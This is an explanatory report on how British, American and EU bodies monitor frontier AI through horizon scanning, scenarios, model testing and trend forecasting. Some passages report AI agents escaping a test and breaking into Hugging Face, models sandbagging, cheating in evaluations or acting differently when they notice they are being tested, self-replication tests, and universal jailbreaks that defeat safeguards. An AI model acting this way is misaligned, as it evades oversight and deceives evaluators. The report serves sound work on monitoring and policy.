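# How governments monitor frontier AI: horizon scanning, model testing and the use of outside forecasters

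## What the monitoring units are and what kinds of work they do

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023 several governments have employed their own staff to find out what these models can do and what risks they bring. The best known of the new units is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models and advises ministers. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. CAISSI has had two earlier names. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers under the AI Act, and a panel of independent scientists can warn it of dangers. Britain's older Government Office for Science looks at technology in general, often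 years ahead.

### Why governments wanted a view of their own

Very few officials anywhere could judge what ChatGPT meant when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, joined the British government in June 2023 to chair what became the AI Security Institute (AISI). He recalled in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the whole Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher when he arrived. The leading developers employed hundreds and had each model for months before anyone else did, so officials had to ask the company selling a chatbot whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

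At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 11 countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on safety evaluations. Within months, Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had tested a frontier model before its release, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. The British government of the day put testing ahead of legislation, partly as a substitute for it, because it thought early or overly broad regulation could damage innovation.

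Governments were also too slow. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that had none. Hogarth argued that government could keep pace only by working as software firms do, releasing early and revising often. In May 2024 his team expected developers to turn to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions), but said it was unsure what agents would be able to do by the end of 2025.

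Developers still have a head start, though it has shrunk. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to the minister for AI in September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements cover such incidents and whether voluntary commitments are still enough. A testing agreement lets officials examine a model, but does not by itself let them see what happens during the developer's own experiments, where this incident began.

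### Five kinds of work

Officials and journalists often use "monitoring" to refer to at least five activities, which are used to answer different questions and fail in different ways.

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change that may matter to policy. Scanners read research papers, follow product launches and investment, interview specialists, and give ministers a list of developments to consider, without assigning probabilities to them. They often also write scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures used to test plans. The Government Office for Science's team for this work is called Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies. A scan fails if it misses something or lists so much that nobody acts on any of it.

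A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Testers choose a task, give the model tools and a computing budget, and count how often it succeeds. AISI's first published exercise, in April 2024, tested publicly available models on cyber security, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and the strength of their safeguards. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse, got past the safeguards. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, and too little effort leads them to underestimate it. A model may also play down its abilities under test, a behavior known as sandbagging, which AISI has been trying to detect (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super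 Intelligence (CAISSI)* page features a research post on agents that cheat in evaluations.

Trend monitoring means repeatedly measuring the same quantities, such as test scores, computing power and the number of users. Its value depends on keeping the measures consistent, so that results can be compared over time. The main official example is AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which draws on two years of the institute's own tests.

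A forecast gives a date and a probability or range for a future event or quantity, so that somebody can later score it. An analyst who extends a trend line on a chart has made a forecast only after committing to a date and a range.

Formal alerting means issuing warnings under written rules that set out who may issue them, on what grounds and to whom. In the clearest example, the EU's scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

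### One test result, five uses

Suppose that a government unit has built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 30 steps, from a first foothold to the theft of a protected database. The best model so far reached step 16. A new one reaches step 22. (The numbers here are invented.)

Most of the evaluators' remaining work is to specify the conditions behind this result. They need to report whether 22 is the average of ten attempts or the best of them, how much computing each attempt used, and whether the network had defenders who could detect and remove the intruder. If it had none, the result is good evidence that the model can chain many steps together, but weak evidence that it would get past a bank's security team.

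People who monitor trends need earlier scores to interpret the 22. Suppose the last three record-holders, six months apart, reached steps 10, 13 and 16. The new gain of six steps is double the usual three, which looks like acceleration. But if the testers also raised the computing budget tenfold this time, they need to rerun the old model on the new budget. If it now reaches step 19, three of the six steps came from the budget and three from the new model, so the model's gain is exactly on trend.

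A forecaster would turn the result into a claim such as "there is a 70% chance that by December 31, 2027 some model will complete all 30 steps in at least half of its attempts." The Brier score, a common way to grade such claims, is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. This forecaster would score 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. One score is too little to judge a forecaster by, but a few dozen show whether the forecaster's 70% can be trusted.

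Horizon scanners would not much care whether the number was 22 or 24. They would consider it alongside other signs, such as a rise in ransom demands to small hospitals or the arrival of capable models that anyone can download, and ask which departments would be in trouble if a serious intrusion cost a hundredth of what it costs now. They would then give the health ministry a question to consider, without attaching a probability.

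To send a formal "qualified alert", the EU panel would need reasons to connect this particular model to harm in Europe, for instance that it is already on sale with weak safeguards. Reaching step 22 of 30 in a simulation would not be enough, because that is not in itself a concrete risk to anyone.

Officials can also give warnings outside any procedure, as they did with the most prominent warning of 2026. At the end of November, AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Their letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), is known mainly from what Burnham told a parliamentary committee and from the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors judged that AI which improves itself without human involvement had come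 much closer in recent months, and said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They believed that capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee them on the present course, but said they "remain highly uncertain".

The letter's warning is neither a forecast nor a formal alert, as this report uses those terms. The quoted passages give no date or probability, so nobody can score them. Yet Burnham cited the letter within a day or so to support the international accord he wants from the G20 group of large economies. A warning can evidently get attention without a formal procedure, at least when the head of government already wants to listen.

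### The main units

| | UK AI Security Institute | UK Government Office for Science | US center at NIST (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Cabinet Office since July 2026, DSIT before | DSIT until its break-up in July 2026, but functionally independent | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | European Commission |
| Founded | November 2023, out of a taskforce set up that year | 2007 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
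| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | Executive decision | Commission decision; duties under the AI Act |
| Leadership and staff | Two directors; over 100 technical staff | Government chief scientific adviser | Acting director only (November 2026) | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all tasks |
| Budget | £60 million in 2026/27, with £120 million more announced | Part of a wider science and research line | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
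| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | No testing role | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to demand access |

The American testing center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press investigation in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). This matches the research spending plans in DSIT (2025), which gave the British institute, AISI, £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. At $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is $80 million, eight times the American sum. At $250,000 per person, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. OpenAI, whose models the American center exists to test, has asked policymakers to give the center more money.

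The ratio may already be out of date. DSIT had intended the flat £60 million a year to maintain current operations for four years. Less than seven months into the first of those years, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If ministers spread it evenly over the three years from April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year and the American center about a thirteenth of that. The Government Office for Science's budget is harder to work out because DSIT (2026), in its budget memorandum to parliament, put the office under the same heading as the Met Office, the UK Space Agency and the main research funder.

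Staffing levels reflect funding. DSIT (2026) reported in its July annual report that AISI had over 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. The American center dismissed one director in April 2026, days after hiring him, and his successor resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its research. AISI has had a milder upheaval. Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of government, when he broke up DSIT in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The fact sheet doesn't list a new department for the Government Office for Science.

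The two centers' duties partly overlap, and neither center's list includes forecasting. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its mission is to monitor AI development, evaluate risks to national security and public safety, work on safeguards, and inform policymakers at home and in allied countries. It also runs crisis exercises for other parts of government and has over £15 million in grant funding for outside research. NIST asks its center for unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center must also assess foreign models and the state of international competition, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. That last duty, which AISI does not have, makes the American center an advocate for some of the products it tests.

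The British and American centers were each called an "AI Safety Institute" until 2025, when both dropped the word "safety". Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. The stated reason for the new name was to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), published by the defense and aerospace trade body ADS. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used for too long as a pretext for censorship and regulation. By the end of the year, the international network of such institutes had also changed its name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

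CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026, probably because of an executive order that required the whole executive branch to call AI "Super Intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order. It is hard to tell how much the new names changed the work. Beaumont, AISI's director in 2025, welcomed a clearer and more focused remit, but the letter of November 2026 is about losing control of AI altogether, which is a very broad safety concern.

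### Units in other countries

Several other governments have set up similar units, most of which are smaller and have produced less work on frontier models. Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 and that September published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Singapore gave the role to a university research center in May 2024. South Korea and Canada set up institutes in November 2024 (Canada's is also abbreviated to CAISI). France created INESIA in January 2025 by linking existing public bodies. All five countries took part in a joint test of AI agents, whose July 2025 results covered data leaks, fraud and cyber security in several languages. India announced an institute in January 2025 that works through universities on projects such as detecting deepfakes and reducing bias. Australia announced its institute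 in November 2025, to start in early 2026, so it has had less than a year to publish anything.

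## Horizon scanning and scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has produced two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030, one in 2023 and one in June 2026. It has not said how likely any of the ten scenarios is. The scenarios are useful for finding weak points in a plan but, without likelihoods, much less useful for deciding how much to spend on fixing them.

### From signals to scenarios

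GO-Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* defines "foresight" as using specific tools, such as horizon scanning and scenarios, to think about the future. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) describes 12 of these tools and suggests ways to combine them. A team starts by agreeing on a question, which has to be neither too narrow nor too broad. For example, a team that asks about the future of the car will probably miss changes it would notice if it asked about the future of mobility.

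The team then gathers material, which can take about six weeks. Scanners collect early signs of change while interviewers ask officials and outsiders a structured set of questions. The team may also run a Delphi exercise, in which a panel of experts answers several rounds of questionnaires.

Next the team sorts what it has found into "drivers" of change and plots each one on a grid of impact against uncertainty. *Definitions of 12 Essential Futures Tools and the Scenario Planning Framework* briefly describes this step. Drivers that score high on both become the "critical uncertainties" that distinguish one scenario from another. High-impact drivers that are fairly predictable form part of the background to every scenario. In 2023 GO-Science treated improvement in frontier models over the next few years as fairly certain, but treated how capable they would be by 2030 as a critical uncertainty.

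For each critical uncertainty, the team describes two extreme but plausible outcomes and combines them with the outcomes of the others. Two uncertainties give four combinations, but five give 32, which is too many to write up. For GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the AI team grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five large ones. It then compared every outcome with every other and rejected pairs that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. Each rejected pair ruled out eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties could still go either way. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

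The screening is probably the weakest step. Experts thought that unsafe AI would be little used because people would not trust it, and none of the five scenarios from 2023 combines poor safety with heavy use. That assumption may have excluded a scenario that GO-Science now wants every department to consider. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes Take-Off, in which dangerous systems spread quickly because countries and firms are afraid of falling behind.

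### The 2023 scenarios

GO-Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) came out in October as an annex to DSIT's *Frontier AI* (2023), the discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. The government released it with a separate report, which covered security risks up to 2025 and drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

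Staff consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. They included the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, seven people from Google DeepMind, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, academics who study the social effects of technology, and officials from bodies as different as GCHQ and the Food Standards Agency. GO-Science warned that commercial incentives were highly likely to influence what people in the industry say, in private as well as in public.

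The five critical uncertainties were how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can get access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. They produced these scenarios:

- In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers link AI systems together into highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s. A few fast-moving users cause great harm through attacks and accidents, while academics make a series of rapid discoveries. By 2030 terrorist groups are trying to develop bioweapons with these tools.
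- In AI Disrupts the Workforce, large technology companies control narrow systems that mostly work as intended. Firms in accounting, transport and IT use them to cut jobs. Unemployment and poverty rise, and the public turns against AI.
- In AI "Wild West", start-ups, open-source developers and authoritarian states all offer moderately capable systems. Criminals use cloned voices and faces for fraud on a huge scale, and the authorities cannot keep up.
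- In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, a big company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any cognitive task. It passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators suspect that it may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Many people like their new AI assistants.
- In AI Disappoints, systems keep making mistakes and need close supervision. Investors move on to fusion and quantum computing. Most people feel indifferent, though criminals still find victims.

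The office left new British government policies out of all five scenarios so that officials could add their own and see what changed. It also excluded any largely favorable future because most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action. However, a reader who sees five difficult scenarios can easily conclude that experts expect one of them.

The fuller document, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, drew on more than 70 experts and added advice on using the scenarios. Officials can stress-test a policy by checking how it would perform in each one. They can also "backcast", which means choosing a preferred future and working backward to the steps that would lead there, or add shocks, such as a movement of people who refuse to use AI services.

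A research company also tested the scenarios with 32 members of the public, who each attended two workshops. Participants put safety first and preferred the AI Disappoints scenario. One liked it because "society is still here, and jobs are still here". GO-Science acknowledged that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it should have been, and that its focus on risks probably affected the answers.

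In October 2023 the office promised this fuller document "shortly". It is dated January 2024, but the government published it only in April 2025. By then, the turning points that the scenarios placed in 2025 were supposed to be under way. Officials may have had copies earlier, but companies and local authorities, which the office also hoped would use the scenarios, had to wait more than a year.

### The 2026 update

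GO-Science wrote the new set of scenarios with AISI and DSIT. Thirteen departments and other government bodies joined the workshops, and GO-Science thanks 16 outside experts by name. It rewrote the evidence from scratch, often using data from outside groups such as Epoch AI and METR. It also treated job losses and adoption as separate uncertainties, bringing the number of critical uncertainties to six, and scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on all of them.

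| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI progress slows in the first two scenarios. Slow Burn is fairly calm, while in Open Frontier cheap downloadable models nearly match the best, which helps both small businesses and criminals. Progress continues at its recent pace in the next two. In Augmented Growth, the economy booms, and people keep their jobs and direct teams of AI agents. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, and British unemployment reaches recession levels. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the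 leading system has hidden goals that nobody can verify. The scores are rough, since Slow Burn gets 2 for access in an annex but 3 in the scenario itself.

AI in GO-Science's lowest-capability scenario is now much more capable than it was in the 2023 version. In that earlier scenario, AI Disappoints, systems in 2030 struggled with complex reasoning. In its replacement, Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cyber security. GO-Science says that even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. The office also added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities.

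According to GO-Science, departments have used the 2023 scenarios widely. Its one detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), which assumed AI would be highly capable and so used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. DHSC staff extended each one further into the future and asked what it would mean for patients, the workforce and equity. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others, and used the answers to revise the scenarios. The published account describes the method but does not name a policy that changed.

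James Ancell, a head of futures and foresight in another part of government, says in an endorsement in GO-Science's *Update the Futures Toolkit* (2023) that the final step to action is "too often missed, or rushed". GO-Science advises teams to involve decision-makers from the start. It also acknowledges that it is hard to prove afterward that foresight work led to a good idea or prevented a bad one.

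### Foresight units elsewhere

Canada has run a similar exercise on a narrower subject, AI and national security. The Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarizes the workshop. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is part of the Prime Minister's Office, closer to the center of power than GO-Science, which has to persuade departments to use its work.

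The American intelligence community had a long-range unit, the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote a public report every four years on global trends over the next two decades. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that she was closing it.

### Testing one policy against two futures

Suppose the Department for Work and Pensions is considering a retraining guarantee. Anyone who loses an office job to AI could claim a year's training, costing £12,000, and a small payroll levy on employers would raise £600 million a year to pay for it. (The policy and all the numbers in this example are invented.) With ready-made scenarios, four to 16 officials can run a quick test of the policy in a day.

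They begin with the Slow Burn scenario, in which job losses mostly affect junior staff in fields such as customer service, software and accountancy. If 50,000 people claim each year, the scheme costs £600 million, which the levy covers. But the department had planned to train people to install and audit AI systems, and this scenario has few such jobs. Many displaced workers take large pay cuts elsewhere, so the guarantee may not do much good.

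In the Transformation Economy scenario, job losses come suddenly from 2029. If 500,000 people claim, the scheme costs £6 billion. If payrolls have shrunk by 5%, the levy raises £570 million, leaving the scheme about £5.4 billion short. The Treasury cannot easily make up the difference, because income tax receipts are falling and much of the profit from AI goes abroad. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, often in work that needs physical presence or human contact, so a year of training in office skills would not suit most of them.

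The officials should stop relying only on a payroll levy, because it brings in less money just when claims rise. They can add courses in care work, which would be useful in both scenarios. They can also track entry-level vacancies in accountancy and software, and agree now how large a fall would trigger an expansion.

The officials still have to decide whether to pay colleges to reserve extra places. Suppose colleges would reserve 450,000 places for a one-time fee of £300 million, and that having them ready would save £3 billion if Transformation Economy came about and nothing otherwise. The fee is worth paying if the chance of that future is above 10%, since 10% of £3 billion is £300 million. The scenarios revealed this choice to the officials but do not indicate whether the chance is nearer 3% or 30%.

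### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

GO-Science deliberately left out likelihoods. It argues that more data and calculation cannot remove deep uncertainty, and that officials should look for plans that would work in several futures. Its 2023 interviews with experts show why it worries about false precision. Their dates for the first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. A single average would describe almost nobody's view, and a minister who was told "2045" might put the subject aside for a decade. Scenarios also make people spend time on futures they would otherwise dismiss. A department that has already worked through a scenario with 500,000 claims will probably react faster if they arrive.

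The office's case against forecasting is weaker. In a case study on its toolkit, GO-Science calls traditional forecasting insufficient because it relies on past trends and assumes that the world will stay broadly the same. That is a fair criticism of models that only extrapolate, but a forecaster can also give a 20% chance to a break in the trend. GO-Science made better points in 2023. It said that forecasts can draw on too narrow a pool of experts, often over- or underestimate technological progress, and may leave out factors such as public acceptance. Scenario writers also depend on experts, though, and can make the same mistakes.

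By contrast, nobody can score a scenario. AI Disappoints included an "AI bust" in 2025 that set off a brief financial crisis. No such crisis happened, but the office never said how likely it was, so we can't use the miss to assess its judgment. Defenders reply that scoring scenarios misses the point because they are not predictions. I'd accept that for a whole story, but the office also relied on experts to decide which 19 of 32 combinations to discard, and it has no record of how well they judge plausibility.

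Choosing which scenarios to prioritise is a bigger problem in practice. When DHSC set aside Slow Burn and Open Frontier, it in effect assumed that AI progress would not slow down much. That may well be right, but nobody had to estimate how likely it was. GO-Science also implies that Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, is unlikely, because it expects a few large companies to keep dominating frontier AI up to 2030.

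Supporters of scenarios answer that officials can set priorities without knowing how likely each future is, by choosing measures that help in all of them. In its 2023 scenarios, GO-Science listed three such measures: reducing bias in AI models, improving AI skills and working more closely with other countries. These are sensible, but so general that ministers would probably have backed them anyway. It is harder to decide on expensive measures that help in only one or two futures, like the £300 million for college places.

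The office could ask its experts for a probability range for each of the three paths for AI capability (progress slows, continues or takes off) and publish the answers next to the scenarios. The paths barely overlap and cover most of what could happen, and the office already invites departments to use them separately. The department with the retraining scheme would still have to judge how likely mass job losses are on each path, but that is a much narrower question. In 2030, somebody could check the experts' answers. Putting a probability on each whole scenario would not help much. If a scenario depends on six independent conditions, each with an even chance, the chance of all six is 1 in 64. The scenarios also overlap, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%.

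## Trend lines built from government model tests

GO-Science's 2026 scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. AISI has the best official evidence on that question, because it has been giving similar tests to successive models since November 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Two months after publishing that figure, AISI had an internal estimate of 4.7 months. Over two years, task length would grow eightfold at the slower rate and 34-fold at the faster one.

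### From test scores to a doubling time

Testers start with a fixed set of tasks. In AISI's "narrow" cyber suite, each task is a self-contained exercise in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The testers rate each task's difficulty by the experience a person would need to complete it or the time a human expert would take. AISI's experience scale runs from technical non-expert through apprentice (one to three years in cyber security) and practitioner (three to ten years) to expert (at least ten). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 AISI update, reports that staff timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Those estimates could be too high or too low, and other experts might have been quicker.

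Each model then attempts every task several times, normally ten in the 2025 report. It works through a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and instructions and lets it act in steps. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts scores 0.3 on that task, and its overall score is the average across tasks. AISI calculates the error bar from the spread of the task scores:

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

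Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the task scores and $n$ is the number of tasks. Suppose a model averages 50% on 64 tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error is 0.4/8, or five percentage points, so another model that scores 54% may be no better. Running each task 100 times would hardly reduce the error, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the testers chose.

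Scores also depend on elicitation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which staff spent two weeks improving a scaffold, and the same model's success rate on a set of development tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The better scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes, which testers count to measure computing) to reach a 25% success rate. Testers who improve a scaffold therefore have to rerun the old models, as they do after raising the computing budget.

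To get a time horizon, testers fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates, a method that comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. A simple version of the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and $k$ sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $h$ is 60 minutes and $k$ is 1. The model has a 67% chance at a 30-minute task and an 80% chance at a 15-minute task. It therefore has a 50% time horizon of an hour and an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and anyone who quotes a horizon without the success rate could be misleading readers by a factor of four. AISI's own example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on tasks like those in the suite.

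Finally, the testers plot the horizons of the best models at each date and fit an exponential curve:

$$H(m) = H_0 \times 2^{m/d}$$

$H_0$ is the horizon at the start, $m$ is the number of months since then and $d$ is the doubling time. A horizon that starts at 16 minutes and doubles every eight months reaches 45 minutes after one year and a little over two hours after two. If it doubles every 4.7 months instead, it reaches 94 minutes after one year and about nine hours after two. AISI says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

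The same formula gives a doubling time from two measurements:

$$d = \frac{m}{\log_2(H/H_0)}$$

AISI said in 2025 that task length had risen from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. A rise from exactly ten minutes to an hour in 30 months would mean a doubling every 11.6 months. Doubling every eight months would require about 13-fold growth over the same period, for example from five minutes to 67. Both fit AISI's wording, so readers can't confirm the eight-month doubling time from the published endpoints.

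### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI released its first Frontier AI Trends Report on December 18, 2025. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that it had until then mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies. It had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, and the report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promised a "clear, authoritative picture" of what these systems can and cannot do, but AISI called the results a snapshot and said it may generally have underestimated what models can do at their best.

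The institute used several kinds of test: question sets that software can grade, long written tasks such as lab instructions, simulated environments for agents, attacks on safeguards by specialists, and experiments that compare people with and without AI. These are the main changes it found:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | Just over 10%, early 2024 | 50%, 2025 |
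| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Software tasks of over an hour completed | Under 5%, late 2023 | 42%, mid-2025 |
| Biology answers, compared with human experts | 40% worse, 2022 | 60% better, 2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks completed | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

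Most of the charts plot the best score so far, so their lines can never fall. But in later work, AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

**Cyber.** A model first completed an expert-level task in 2025. AISI also tested models in a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker has to complete a chain of steps. It published results for the first three of one range's nine stages, and success rates were low on the second and third. The conclusion that models were good at single exercises but poor at whole attacks was reasonable at the end of 2025 but out of date by April 2026.

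**Chemistry and biology.** AISI used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. Human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook them in biology in the first quarter of 2024 and in chemistry in the third. A 60% lead over the biologists means a score of about 61%, because the lead is relative to their 38%. "PhD-level" describes the experts slightly loosely, since AISI counted some people without doctorates, such as professionals with at least four years in biosecurity policy.

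The experiments with people are more useful for judging risk. Non-experts who used frontier models to write lab instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If, for illustration, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have, with a range of 41% to 66%. AISI checked some AI-written instructions in a real laboratory. It also said that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard lab tasks, but gave no numbers.

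Models also scored almost 90% higher than human experts, in relative terms, on questions about failed experiments. AI judges graded those answers, and AISI said it was still working on how to validate such judges. Models were clearly weaker at designing plasmids, rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences online but struggled to assemble a complete design.

**Autonomy.** AISI's RepliBench tests the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. The trend chart uses 11 of its 20 tests. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The tasks are simplified, and to copy itself in practice a model would have to do them in sequence without anyone noticing. Staff also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging, which means underperforming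 on purpose. They found none, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being evaluated and acted differently. The search could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its intention.

**Safeguards.** The comparison of ten minutes with seven hours is probably the most quoted figure in the report, but it is the weakest as a trend because it covers only two unnamed systems. An expert broke one using a publicly known weakness and had to invent a new attack for the other. A 40-fold rise in six months would mean a doubling about every five weeks, which is not a sound basis for extrapolation. In both cases the expert found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, and AISI found one for every system it tested. Basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to attack, and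 differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted.

**Human influence.** Larger models were more persuasive in conversations about politics, and training a model specifically to persuade had an even bigger effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But in experiments on political knowledge, people who asked a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet. In a survey of almost 2,500 voters, nearly a third of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one for election topics in the week before the 2024 general election.

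A separate survey of 2,028 people found that 33% had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year and 4% did so every day. AISI's summary gives the first figure as "over a third". AISI would need to repeat the survey to show a trend. For finance, it produced a monthly series by classifying over 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions as well as read data.

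### What readers cannot check

AISI published averages without the raw data, and didn't name the models or developers behind its results. It also withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is easier to defend than withholding the names. AISI said that it wanted to show broad trends without comparing companies. It may also have worried about its access, which depends on the developers' goodwill, but developers kept giving it access after it named the models in its cyber updates a few months later.

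Without model names, outsiders can't compare AISI's score for a model with the developer's own score or METR's, or tell whether a jump in the curve came from one company or several. Someone who doubts the eight-month doubling time also can't drop one model and refit the curve without the underlying data.

Another problem is that AISI plotted each model at its original release date, although for some models released before 2025 it had tested a later version. If the later versions were better, the early points on the charts are too high and the real pace was faster than the charts show. AISI acknowledged this but did not mark the affected points. It also often lacked the access needed to retrain models for a task, and it gave them less computing power than they could have used. Both limits lowered scores by an amount readers can't estimate.

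The report contains no forecasts, and AISI said it "should not be read as a forecast". But AISI also said people must take seriously the possibility that the trends will continue, which leaves ministers to extrapolate for themselves. AISI could have given a range for the cyber time horizon at the end of 2026 with little extra work, and anyone could now score it.

### Faster cyber progress in 2026

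By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through problems step by step before answering) appeared. AISI didn't publish that estimate until May, so its public figure was out of date for about three months. Two outside series also suggest doubling times of about four to six months. AISI calculated one from METR's software engineering tests. The other comes from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

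| Estimate | Skill | Measured from | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | Early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR data | Software | Late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
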